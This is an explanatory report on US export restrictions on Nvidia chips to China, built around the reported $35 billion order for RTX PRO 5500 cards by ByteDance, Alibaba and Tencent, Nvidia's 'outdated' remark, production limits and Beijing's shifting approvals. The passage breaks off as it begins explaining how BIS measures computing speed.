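# Nvidia's "outdated" remark on US export restrictions after the $35 billion Chinese order for RTX PRO 5500 cards

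## What was Nvidia allowed to sell to China by October 2026?

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that run most of the world's large AI models. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. It tightened the limits until the spring of 2025 and has partly loosened them since. On 20 October 2026 Reuters reported, in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), that three of China's largest technology companies had ordered more than three million of a new Nvidia graphics card, the RTX PRO 5500. Nvidia called the US restrictions "outdated" in a response reported the same day. Most of the rules in force by then came from four decisions: a first set of limits in October 2022, a revision in October 2023, a licence requirement for one chip in April 2025, and a partial opening in January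 2026.

### Chips and licences

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, was originally a chip for drawing images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. AI models similarly require huge numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. Nvidia sells GPUs in several forms, including data-center chips, which work in large groups joined by very fast links, and workstation cards, which fit into the powerful desktop computers that engineers or film studios might use. These products share much of their underlying technology, so an AI company that cannot get data-center chips may still find a use for workstation cards.

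AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, of which a large model has billions. Training a large model would take far too long on one chip, so thousands share the work and constantly exchange results, and slow links between them delay the whole process. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. It often needs only a few chips, sometimes one, and is usually limited by memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. A chip can therefore be poor at training but still quite good at inference, as is the case with several products Nvidia has made for China.

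An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for chips, keeps the list of goods that need a licence, and decides on applications together with other agencies. A chip whose performance stays below the limits on that list needs no licence for an ordinary commercial sale. For chips above the limits, BIS may apply a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses by default and the licence requirement is in effect a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application on its facts, and more companies apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and officials expected about 100 more applications a year as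 a result.

### The first limits and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

The first restrictions came in August 2022, some weeks before the general rule, according to the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed with the US securities regulator in August 2026. They covered exports to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia of the A100 and H100, Nvidia's leading data-center chips at the time, and of any system containing them.

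The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the general rule on 7 October 2022. It put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list and added licence requirements for goods bound for supercomputers and chip factories in China. The new list entry for high-performance chips took effect on 21 October, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In a notice published that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said advanced computing could be used for "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses". Another law firm, Thompson Hine (2022), quoted the agency's narrower wording, that the rule should restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", and neither statement mentioned commercial rivalry.

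Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and the H800. The limits applied only to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. The new models kept most of the originals' speed for AI work. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, wrote that Nvidia had designed the 800 series for China "to circumvent" the earlier rules. Nvidia calls such products "compliant". Both words describe the same practice of designing chips as close to the limit as the rules allow, and the RTX PRO 5500 belongs to that line of products.

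The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the limits on 17 October 2023. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), again gave Chinese military modernization as the concern. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, added a second aim, saying the update would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions" (The Washington Times, 2023). The main technical change, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' summary, *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, was that the revised test looked at computing power alone. Companies would also have to notify the government about some further chips, the summary says. Because the test no longer counted link speed, chipmakers could not avoid the limits by slowing the links.

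The revision stopped sales of the A800 and the H800. Nvidia's later list of affected products also includes the L4, L40 and L40S, which are smaller data-center chips, and the RTX 4090, a card for video games. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in China now also needed a licence for chips bound for their offices in other countries. BIS had planned to apply the rules after 30 days, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied to the company immediately. Lim cited a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024.

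### The H20 and the 15 percent arrangement

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It came from the same generation as the H100, which Nvidia calls Hopper, but computed far more slowly because the 2023 rules measured computing speed. Nvidia kept its memory bandwidth and its links to other chips strong. The H20 was therefore weak for training but useful for inference, and for about a year it was the main AI product Nvidia could sell in China.

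On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20, too, would need a licence. This time the requirement went directly to the company, and BIS published no general rule. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, the qualities Nvidia had preserved. Nvidia told investors that month that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported that during the quarter it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the requirement arrived, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had a market for.

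The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025, Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it that licences would follow. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Nvidia told investors that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and had granted some licences, but that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under them.

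The licences required Nvidia to pay the US government 15 percent of the revenue, under terms President Trump had negotiated, according to Crouse (2025) in *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*. It is unclear how firm this requirement was. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that no regulation codified it, according to Fortune (2025). In its securities filing, Nvidia described the 15 percent as something officials expected and warned that the arrangement could lead to litigation, according to a second article in Fortune (2025). One possible ground for a challenge is that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. There was almost no revenue to share, because the Chinese government restricted the purchases and Nvidia reported that it could not sell its H20 stock.

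Nvidia also had a weaker product for China. The July post mentioned a new "fully compliant" card in its RTX PRO line of workstation products, and that year Nvidia offered China the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* describes a cut-down design that uses ordinary graphics memory instead of the faster kind in data-center chips and lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Both changes follow closely from the April letter, which restricted chips based on memory bandwidth and link speed. Nvidia aimed the card at inference. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several Chinese companies had said they would buy tens of thousands before a Chinese regulator told them in September 2025 to cancel.

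The AI Diffusion rule comes up often in arguments about export restrictions, though it had little to do with sales to China. The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025. It would have sorted the world into three tiers and required licences for Nvidia's data-center chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. In August 2026 Nvidia still described the content and timing of that replacement as uncertain.

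### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. The H200 is a data-center chip that Nvidia had not weakened for the Chinese market, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory. Eight months earlier the US government had stopped sales to China of the H20, a much slower chip of the same generation.

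The official reasons had changed along with the policy. Trump said the decision would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS press release that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule is still based on national security, but it defines that interest differently from the notices of 2022 and 2023. It aims to preserve American leadership in AI and to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which leaves room for many chip sales to China as long as the United States has more and better chips.

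The rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026, moved the H200, comparable chips from other makers, and anything less advanced from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (the government's measure of computing speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The applicant must also certify a long list of things, or the presumption of denial applies.

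Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order, and that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of that chip, measured in total processing performance.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Military and military-intelligence users, and anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and secures the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Such a buyer also may not give a model trained on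 the chips to a user the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Much of this depends on what the Chinese company tells Nvidia and Nvidia passes on, though BIS reserves the right to check.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal.

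The government also collects its money through this testing requirement. Nvidia has its chips made mostly in Taiwan. An H200 sold lawfully to a customer in Shanghai must first enter the United States for inspection, and it incurs a 25 percent tariff on entry. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the tariff was introduced alongside the licensing rule and used the same performance thresholds. An import tariff looks easier to defend than a charge on exports, which may be why the 25 percent took this form when the 15 percent never became a regulation. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

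The opening is also limited to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center it runs in Malaysia, for example, the application still faces a presumption of denial.

Nvidia began receiving licences for small quantities in February 2026. By May BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026), but Beijing had not yet formally approved the imports. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-center revenue, or under $900 million, and the company had used only a fraction of what its licences allowed.

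### What was left in October 2026

In its August filing, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center computing market because it had no competitive product that both the US and Chinese governments would accept for wide sale. It could still ship products it called uncontrolled, "such as gaming and workstation GPUs".

The RTX PRO 5500 joined the second category the following month. By 28 September, when The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) described the card as newly unveiled, China's industry ministry was asking large companies how many they planned to buy. Reuters called the card less powerful than the data-center chips but among the most powerful Nvidia products still available to Chinese buyers. The B300 data-center chip, at the top of the range, belongs to Blackwell, the generation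 after Hopper. It is too powerful to qualify under the January rule, so the presumption of denial still applies, which in practice is a ban.

These rules all govern the sale and shipment of hardware. Renting computing power from a foreign data center is a separate matter, and Congress was still considering a bill on it in August 2026. The Commerce Department then issued an interim rule on foreign use of American computing technology, as *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November. The table shows the position at the time of Nvidia's remark, before the interim rule.

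| Nvidia product | Type | US position on sales to China, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | Data-center chip, Blackwell generation | Barred |
| H200 | Data-center chip, Hopper generation | Licence required; case-by-case review under the January 2026 conditions, with a 25 percent tariff |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation card | Open to Chinese buyers |

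## What did the three companies order, and what did Nvidia say?

Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs one of China's most popular chatbots, Alibaba combines online shopping with a large cloud-computing business, and Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat. The companies ordered the card when it was only a month old, before they had received samples. Nvidia planned to send out the first samples in December and start commercial shipments in early 2027.

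### The size of the order

At $11,400 each, three million cards would cost $34.2 billion, which is close to the reported $35 billion. This does little to confirm the order, because the reported value may have been calculated by multiplying the number of cards by the price. BNN Bloomberg, which carried the Reuters text, called it a "potential combined value".

The $11,400 figure for the card is a pre-order price that two people gave to Reuters, and it could change. On 21 October Nvidia's product page still showed the card as "coming soon" and gave no public price, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal. But some outlets referred to a list price, including Free Press Journal in *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. Some also treated the $35 billion as already spent. Tom's Hardware's *China’s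 tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* said the companies had "reportedly spent" it.

The $35 billion total is provisional, but it equals about two-fifths of Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. It is also roughly forty times the maximum possible revenue from H200 shipments to China that quarter.

Reuters got its figures from three people, whom it did not name because they were not authorized to speak to the media. Not all three vouched for every figure.

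| What Reuters reported | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The three companies ordered more than 3 million cards, worth over $35 billion | Two |
| The cards cost about $11,400 each | Two |
| Orders from all customers in China exceed 6 million cards | Two |
| The companies want the cards mainly for inference | Three |
| Nvidia cannot guarantee that it will fill the orders | Three |
| Nvidia's partners may receive 5 to 10 percent of what they requested | One |
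| Nvidia can make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027 | One |

The size of the order is therefore better supported than the two supply figures. But two people may have seen the same document, in which case the second account adds little. The many articles that repeated the story over the next day also add little, since they drew on Reuters.

### What the cards are for

The companies plan to use the cards mainly to answer chatbot requests, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, published by The Next Web. The card's preliminary specifications, listed by 凤凰网, suit that work. The card has 84 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,398 gigabytes from it each second. A model with 70 billion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so it fits on one card. In a simple design, the card reads the whole model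 once for every word fragment it produces. That allows about 20 fragments a second for one user, and more in total when the card handles several requests at once. An operator can also split the card in two, with up to 42 gigabytes for each half, and run a smaller model on each.

Although these are classed as workstation cards, most are presumably bound for data centers, since three companies do not need three million of them for their engineers' workstations. At the maximum of 600 watts each, 3.07 million cards would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling or the computers that house the cards.

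By December, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had found in early tests that they could pre-train small AI models by linking large numbers of the cards, according to the technology publication The Information, cited in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026). Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, takes more computing power than any other stage of training. Doing it on workstation cards uses more electricity and costs more to run than doing it on data-center chips. "Mainly inference" was thus a fair description of the buyers' plans in October, but the cards are not limited to that use.

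The rush is odd because Chinese companies had shown little interest a year earlier in the RTX 6000D, which performs about as well as the RTX PRO 5500, according to the specifications that Free Press Journal compared. Two of Reuters' sources, cited by Stan, said the companies had hoped in 2025 that Washington would soon allow sales of more powerful chips. That hope faded as the restrictions stayed in place, and computing capacity remained scarce.

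This is plausible, but it leaves out the Chinese government's role. In September 2025 a Chinese regulator told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX 6000D. A year later China's industry ministry was telling some companies that it intended to approve purchases of the new card, according to a report by The Information cited in *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia’s RTX Pro 5500* (Stan, 2026). A company might have wanted both cards equally but ordered only the one its government seemed ready to accept.

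### One word from Nvidia

The Next Web gave Stan's October article a separate title for search engines and social media, in which Nvidia "blames" curbs described as "outdated", a word the title itself puts in quotation marks. The headline on the article is neutral and mentions only the orders.

Of these words, only "outdated" can be treated as Nvidia's own. "Blames" is an editor's verb, and the title does not specify what Nvidia blames the restrictions for. A reader could easily conclude that Nvidia held them responsible for the cards it could not deliver. Calling a rule outdated is a weaker claim, since an old rule need not cause a shortage. Reuters' sources attributed the expected shortfall to demand far above Nvidia's planned production.

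Without the full sentence, it is also unclear which restrictions Nvidia meant. Of the rules in force that day, the limits on computing speed that stopped sales of the A800 and H800 dated from October 2023. Nvidia had not yet announced the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX PRO 5500. The conditions for the H200 dated from January 2026, nine months earlier. If "outdated" just means old, it fits the 2023 limits far better than the H200 conditions.

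The remark could equally be a judgement on the reasoning behind the rules. Companies often call a policy outdated when they think the facts it was based on have changed, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company lost practically all of its once dominant position in Chinese AI data centers because of the restrictions, as BNN Bloomberg noted. But Nvidia made that argument on other occasions, and the word "outdated" doesn't prove that it was repeating the argument on 20 October. We also can't tell from the word what harm Nvidia thought the rules were doing or what it wanted in their place. A company can call rules outdated because it wants them abolished, or because it wants the thresholds raised every year as chips improve.

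The evidence on whether Nvidia confirmed the orders is thin. HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), a short item on a small Hungarian hardware site, reported the next day that a spokesperson had acknowledged growing demand but that the companies had not officially confirmed the orders. The item contains no quotation and does not make clear whose spokesperson it was. If the spokesperson was Nvidia's, the company commented on demand in general and on US policy but did not confirm the figure of three million cards, which came from Reuters' sources.

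### The comment in September

Three weeks earlier, Nvidia had apparently cited both US and Chinese restrictions. The Information broke the news about the industry ministry on Sunday, 27 September, and Stan noted that Nvidia had not commented publicly by then. By Tuesday, Nvidia had responded that American companies still faced both US export controls and Chinese limits on imports of American products, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *中國或將對英偉達開放市場* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

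This is a paraphrase by a state outlet of a country that is itself under US export restrictions, so the outlet is not a neutral reporter of complaints about them. The paraphrase is reasonable evidence of the gist of Nvidia's remark but poor evidence of its wording. Nvidia's reported comment about China does match events. Washington had cleared H200 sales to Chinese companies earlier in the year, yet ByteDance and Tencent were under instructions to keep their first shipments in Hong Kong, outside mainland China, as Stan recalled in the September article.

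The difference between the two comments may partly reflect what reporters asked. In September they asked about a decision in Beijing, so Chinese import limits were an obvious thing to mention. In October they asked about a large order for a weaker chip, which Reuters had presented as a consequence of US restrictions. The October statement may also have mentioned China in a part that no title quoted. Still, the September comment is the fuller account of Nvidia's position. Someone who knows only the word "outdated" could conclude that US rules were the only obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China, but Nvidia had reportedly described the situation differently earlier that autumn.

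### From six million cards to ten million

Reuters reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than three million cards, and that all customers in China together had ordered more than six million. Later coverage made the two totals easy to confuse.

In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put the order at twice the headline figure from two weeks earlier. The new figure was Reuters' larger total from October, converted into dollars, and does not show that anyone had ordered more. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives the number of cards behind the $70 billion as six million, which at $11,400 each come to $68.4 billion.

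At the start of December, 정 reported a real increase, with orders in China passing ten million cards. At $11,000 each, the price the industry expected by then, ten million cards would cost $110 billion. The article also mentions six million cards, but as the number Nvidia plans to make over the next one to two years. Selling all of them would bring in $66 billion.

Some of the growth may reflect a real need for more cards. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for exports of AI chips to foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The Chinese companies had been renting powerful Nvidia chips abroad to develop their models. Once renting became harder, a card they could own at home became more valuable, and the pre-training tests gave them another reason to buy.

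But orders placed during a shortage are a poor measure of demand. Suppose a company needs 100,000 cards and hears that the supplier, which divides its stock in proportion to orders, will fill about 10 percent of each one. The company then has reason to order a million. When other customers do the same, total orders rise and the supplier can fill a smaller share of each, which gives customers reason to order still more. Supply chain researchers call this shortage gaming. Orders can also overstate demand when a product is sold through several partners, because a buyer may place the same order with two of them and cancel whichever is slower.

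The buyers of the RTX PRO 5500 had good reason to inflate their orders. By October Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. If the three companies had inflated their orders to match, they would have needed only 150,000 to 300,000 of the three million cards they ordered. That is an extreme case, and there is no direct evidence that they inflated their orders at all. Reuters' sources described a real shortage of computing capacity, and these companies have very large numbers of users to serve. Whether they over-ordered depends heavily on the terms, because a buyer who has paid a deposit or must pay to cancel will be much more careful than one who can cancel for free.

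Nvidia's production plan is stronger evidence of demand than the orders, because Nvidia loses money if it makes too many cards. It took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when it lost its market for the H20. The plan for six million cards suggests Nvidia believes a good part of the demand is real, though some of those cards will go to customers outside China. Demand could exceed the plan, since Nvidia might well make more cards if it had the factory capacity.

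## Was it the US restrictions that kept the order from being filled?

The US restrictions were not the main reason. Nvidia was free to sell the card to Chinese companies, but it expected to deliver only a small share of the orders because it could not make enough cards. The restrictions did contribute to the rush for this one product, and the Chinese government could still have stopped the sale.

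Nvidia does not seem to have claimed that US restrictions kept the order from being filled. In late September, when reporters asked about Beijing's plans for the card, a spokesperson replied that US firms faced "a combination of outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports", according to The News International. In early November, Bloomberg asked about the small deliveries and received almost the same reply, according to Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026). The spokesperson declined to discuss shipment numbers. The remark of 20 October came between these two replies and also used the word "outdated", so it was probably the same stock answer. Nvidia first gave that answer three weeks before Reuters reported a shortage, so the company is very unlikely to have written it to explain the shortage.

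### How many cards Nvidia could make

In October, Reuters' sources spoke of deliveries of 5 to 10 percent and of at most three million cards worldwide in 2027. For the three companies, 5 to 10 percent would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth about $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Even the higher figure is only about 3 percent of that.

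The two supply figures are hard to reconcile. Customers in China had ordered more than six million cards, so three million, if all sent to China, would have filled up to half of those orders. Filling 5 to 10 percent would give them only 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Perhaps Nvidia meant to sell most of the cards elsewhere or expected to make far fewer than three million. The percentage may also have covered only the first deliveries, since BNN Bloomberg gives no period for it.

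Bloomberg's report of 4 November is easier to interpret because it gives dates. According to Europa Press, the buyers expected about 1 percent of six million cards within four months, with several thousand arriving by the end of the year and tens of thousands around February. Nvidia had never planned to start commercial shipments before the first quarter of 2027, so the four months cover only the samples and the first weeks of normal deliveries. This makes the drop from 5 to 10 percent less steep than it looks.

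Bloomberg also gave a figure of 700,000 cards delivered by the end of 2027, about 12 percent of the orders. Radar Digital says this figure comes from an internal projection by one of the main buyers. It compares the figure with the six million cards ordered by all customers, which suggests that the projection covers all of China. If the buyer was projecting only its own deliveries, three buyers of that size would receive about two million cards.

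In December, 정 cited The Information's figure of six million cards over the next one to two years. Over two years, that is three million a year, which matches the ceiling reported in October. Making them all in one year would mean Nvidia had doubled its plan within about six weeks, which seems less likely because chip companies book factory time well in advance.

| Date of report | Forecast | Cards | Share of Chinese orders at the time |
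|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | What partners might receive, no period given | 300,000 to 600,000 | 5 to 10 percent |
| 20 October | World production in 2027 | 3 million at most | 50 percent at most |
| 4 November | Deliveries to China within four months | About 60,000 | 1 percent |
| 4 November | Deliveries by the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 12 percent |
| 2 December | World production over one to two years | 6 million | 60 percent at most |

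For the two production figures, the last column is calculated as if every card went to China. Even then, a large part of the orders would remain unfilled.

Some evidence of scarcity does not depend on anonymous sources' delivery forecasts. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reported that Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, had disclosed a purchase of 20,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards on 13 October. The company warned investors that short supply or foreign technology rules could delay or reduce the delivery. The article also reported that the RTX 6000D had doubled in price in China since Nvidia stopped making it. Chinese companies had previously avoided that card because they thought it too expensive for its performance. If buyers now pay twice as much for it, the need for computing power is real, even if some of the new orders are inflated.

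### Why Nvidia did not plan to make more

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, has limited capacity. According to Stan, two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to devote much of its share of that capacity from 2027 to Rubin, its next platform for large data centers. TSMC declined to comment. According to Europa Press, Nvidia generally prioritizes the more advanced and more profitable chips that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use.

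How directly the card competes with Rubin depends on which stage of production is short of capacity. TSMC first makes the processors on silicon wafers. Data-center chips then go through an advanced packaging step called CoWoS, which places the processor beside stacks of very fast memory. In 2025 Reuters' sources said that an earlier card for China would use ordinary graphics memory and not need CoWoS, according to The Express Tribune. The RTX PRO 5500 also uses ordinary graphics memory. If it doesn't need CoWoS either, making more of the cards would take no packaging capacity from Rubin, and the two products would compete mainly for TSMC's wafer production.

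In 2025, the sources expected the earlier card to cost $6,500 to $8,000, partly because it was simpler to make. The H20 had sold for $10,000 to $12,000, and the RTX PRO 5500 costs as much, at about $11,400. So the card is probably quite profitable, and Nvidia seems to be limiting its production only because Rubin is worth more to the company.

The US and Chinese governments may have reduced the supply indirectly. Nvidia has to reserve factory time and buy memory months before it sells a card. In 2025 it lost its Chinese customers twice, first for the H20 because of Washington and then for the RTX 6000D because of Beijing. A cautious company would then plan a small production run for its next Chinese product. This is a guess about Nvidia's planning, but it would explain why the company was so unprepared when Beijing became more welcoming in September 2026.

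### Beijing's bans and approvals

The Chinese government had already stopped several purchases of Nvidia products that US rules allowed. In the summer of 2025, weeks after Nvidia reached a deal with Trump on sales to China, the country's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. The regulator cited data security, according to Liu's article in The Information, *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*.

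In September 2025, the same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered companies to cancel purchases of the RTX 6000D. The Financial Times reported this first, as Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) noted. A few hours later, Bloomberg published an account from its own sources, which Bloomberg Government carried. The order is therefore well supported, but its scope is less clear. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) described a ban on Nvidia's AI chips that included the RTX 6000D, while Bloomberg's sources mentioned only that card.

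Beijing kept up the pressure in spring 2026, telling its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX 6000D, and arguing that Chinese chips now matched them, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. On 15 May Chinese customs added the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, to its list of banned goods. The Financial Times saw a document confirming this, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The banned card is a version of the RTX 5090, which uses the same underlying chip as the RTX PRO 5500.

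The H200 shows that a US licence is of little use without China's consent. In January 2026 Jensen Huang said Nvidia was treating purchase orders as a sign of Chinese approval and did not expect a formal announcement, according to RTÉ. But by May the US approvals had reportedly led to no deliveries, and Trump said publicly that China was blocking the purchases.

Beijing treated the RTX PRO 5500 differently. The industry ministry signalled its approval in September 2026, when Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. By October, Beijing's bans were no longer the main reason to expect a shortfall, because Nvidia was warning customers about its production and would have had too few cards even if China had granted every permit.

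Beijing could still become an obstacle. The ministry had signalled an intention, which is weaker than a permit, and other parts of the government had imposed the earlier bans. As happened with Nvidia's H200, Chinese companies may order chips before they know whether they can import them. Most of the cards will not arrive until well into 2027, and the policy could change again before then.

### What the US restrictions changed

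The US restrictions did not block the RTX PRO 5500, but they largely explain why so many companies wanted it. The B300 was barred and the H200 was held up, so Chinese buyers who might have split their spending among several Nvidia products all turned to the same workstation card. The extra demand made the shortage worse, and the November rule on foreign data centers probably added to it.

Washington could also withdraw the permission before most of the cards arrive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tansun's warning about foreign technology rules was therefore reasonable, but it concerned a future risk, whereas the forecasts of small deliveries assumed the card would stay legal.

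Chinese companies would probably have ended up with much more computing power if Washington had instead let them buy data-center chips freely and Beijing had not objected. In March 2026 US officials discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Three companies at that limit would have received 225,000 chips. Nvidia rates the H200's memory bandwidth at 4,800 gigabytes a second, about 3.4 times that of the RTX PRO 5500. By that measure, which matters most for inference, 225,000 H200s are equivalent to about 770,000 of the cards. That is more than the 700,000 cards in Bloomberg's forecast for the end of 2027, even with a cap on purchases and an older chip.

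However, most of this gain would have come at the expense of other customers, at least for the first year or two. Looser US licensing does not give TSMC more production lines or increase the supply of fast memory. While both are scarce, a data-center chip that goes to Alibaba is one that another company does not get.

Without the restrictions, the world's total computing power might have risen slightly. Nvidia has to reduce the chip's performance to stay below the US limits, so the same silicon produces less computing power. Chipmakers often build their weaker models from chips with small defects, so the loss is smaller than it seems. The effect could be larger over a longer period. If Nvidia could rely on Chinese buyers for many years, it would have reason to reserve more capacity, and TSMC would have reason to build more. But a new chip factory takes years to build, so the added capacity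 would not have helped with cards ordered in October 2026.

### Supply for American buyers

If Nvidia's customers compete for the same factory capacity, sales to China may leave American companies with fewer chips. Supporters of a bill that would have put US buyers first made this argument, and the January 2026 conditions for the H200 reflect the same concern. Nvidia rejected the argument in September 2025, when a spokesperson told Reuters that the company never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

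The evidence on the RTX PRO 5500 mostly supports Nvidia. The company expected to send Chinese buyers only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, and it was reportedly reserving much of its later capacity for Rubin, which American AI companies want. The card also doesn't seem to need the advanced packaging that data-center chips require. American companies that want the card may have to wait longer, but the largest US buyers would lose little.

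Nvidia's reply is less convincing for data-center chips. The H200 and the B300 need advanced packaging and very fast memory, as do the chips Nvidia sells to American AI companies. Nvidia could supply more of them to China without reducing supply to other customers only if it had spare capacity for both packaging and memory, or could add it quickly.

American buyers have an advantage partly because the restrictions keep Chinese companies from bidding for the most profitable chips. Even on the H200, the 25 percent tariff means Nvidia earns less from a Chinese buyer than from an American one paying the same price. If Washington allowed sales of the B300 without a tariff, ByteDance could offer as much as OpenAI, and Nvidia would have much less commercial reason to serve the American company first.

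## Why can the RTX PRO 5500 be exported, and is the limit it meets out of date?

Nvidia can sell the RTX PRO 5500 to China without a licence because the card stays below two limits and counts as a workstation product. The limit on computing speed dates from October 2023, and the limit on memory bandwidth from April 2025. The card is under the bandwidth limit by about 2 gigabytes a second. Calling these limits outdated can mean either that they have become too strict or that they have become too easy to get around.

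### How BIS measures computing speed

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the entry around "simplified control paragraphs" (Federal Register, 2023) based on total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on chipmakers' data sheets.

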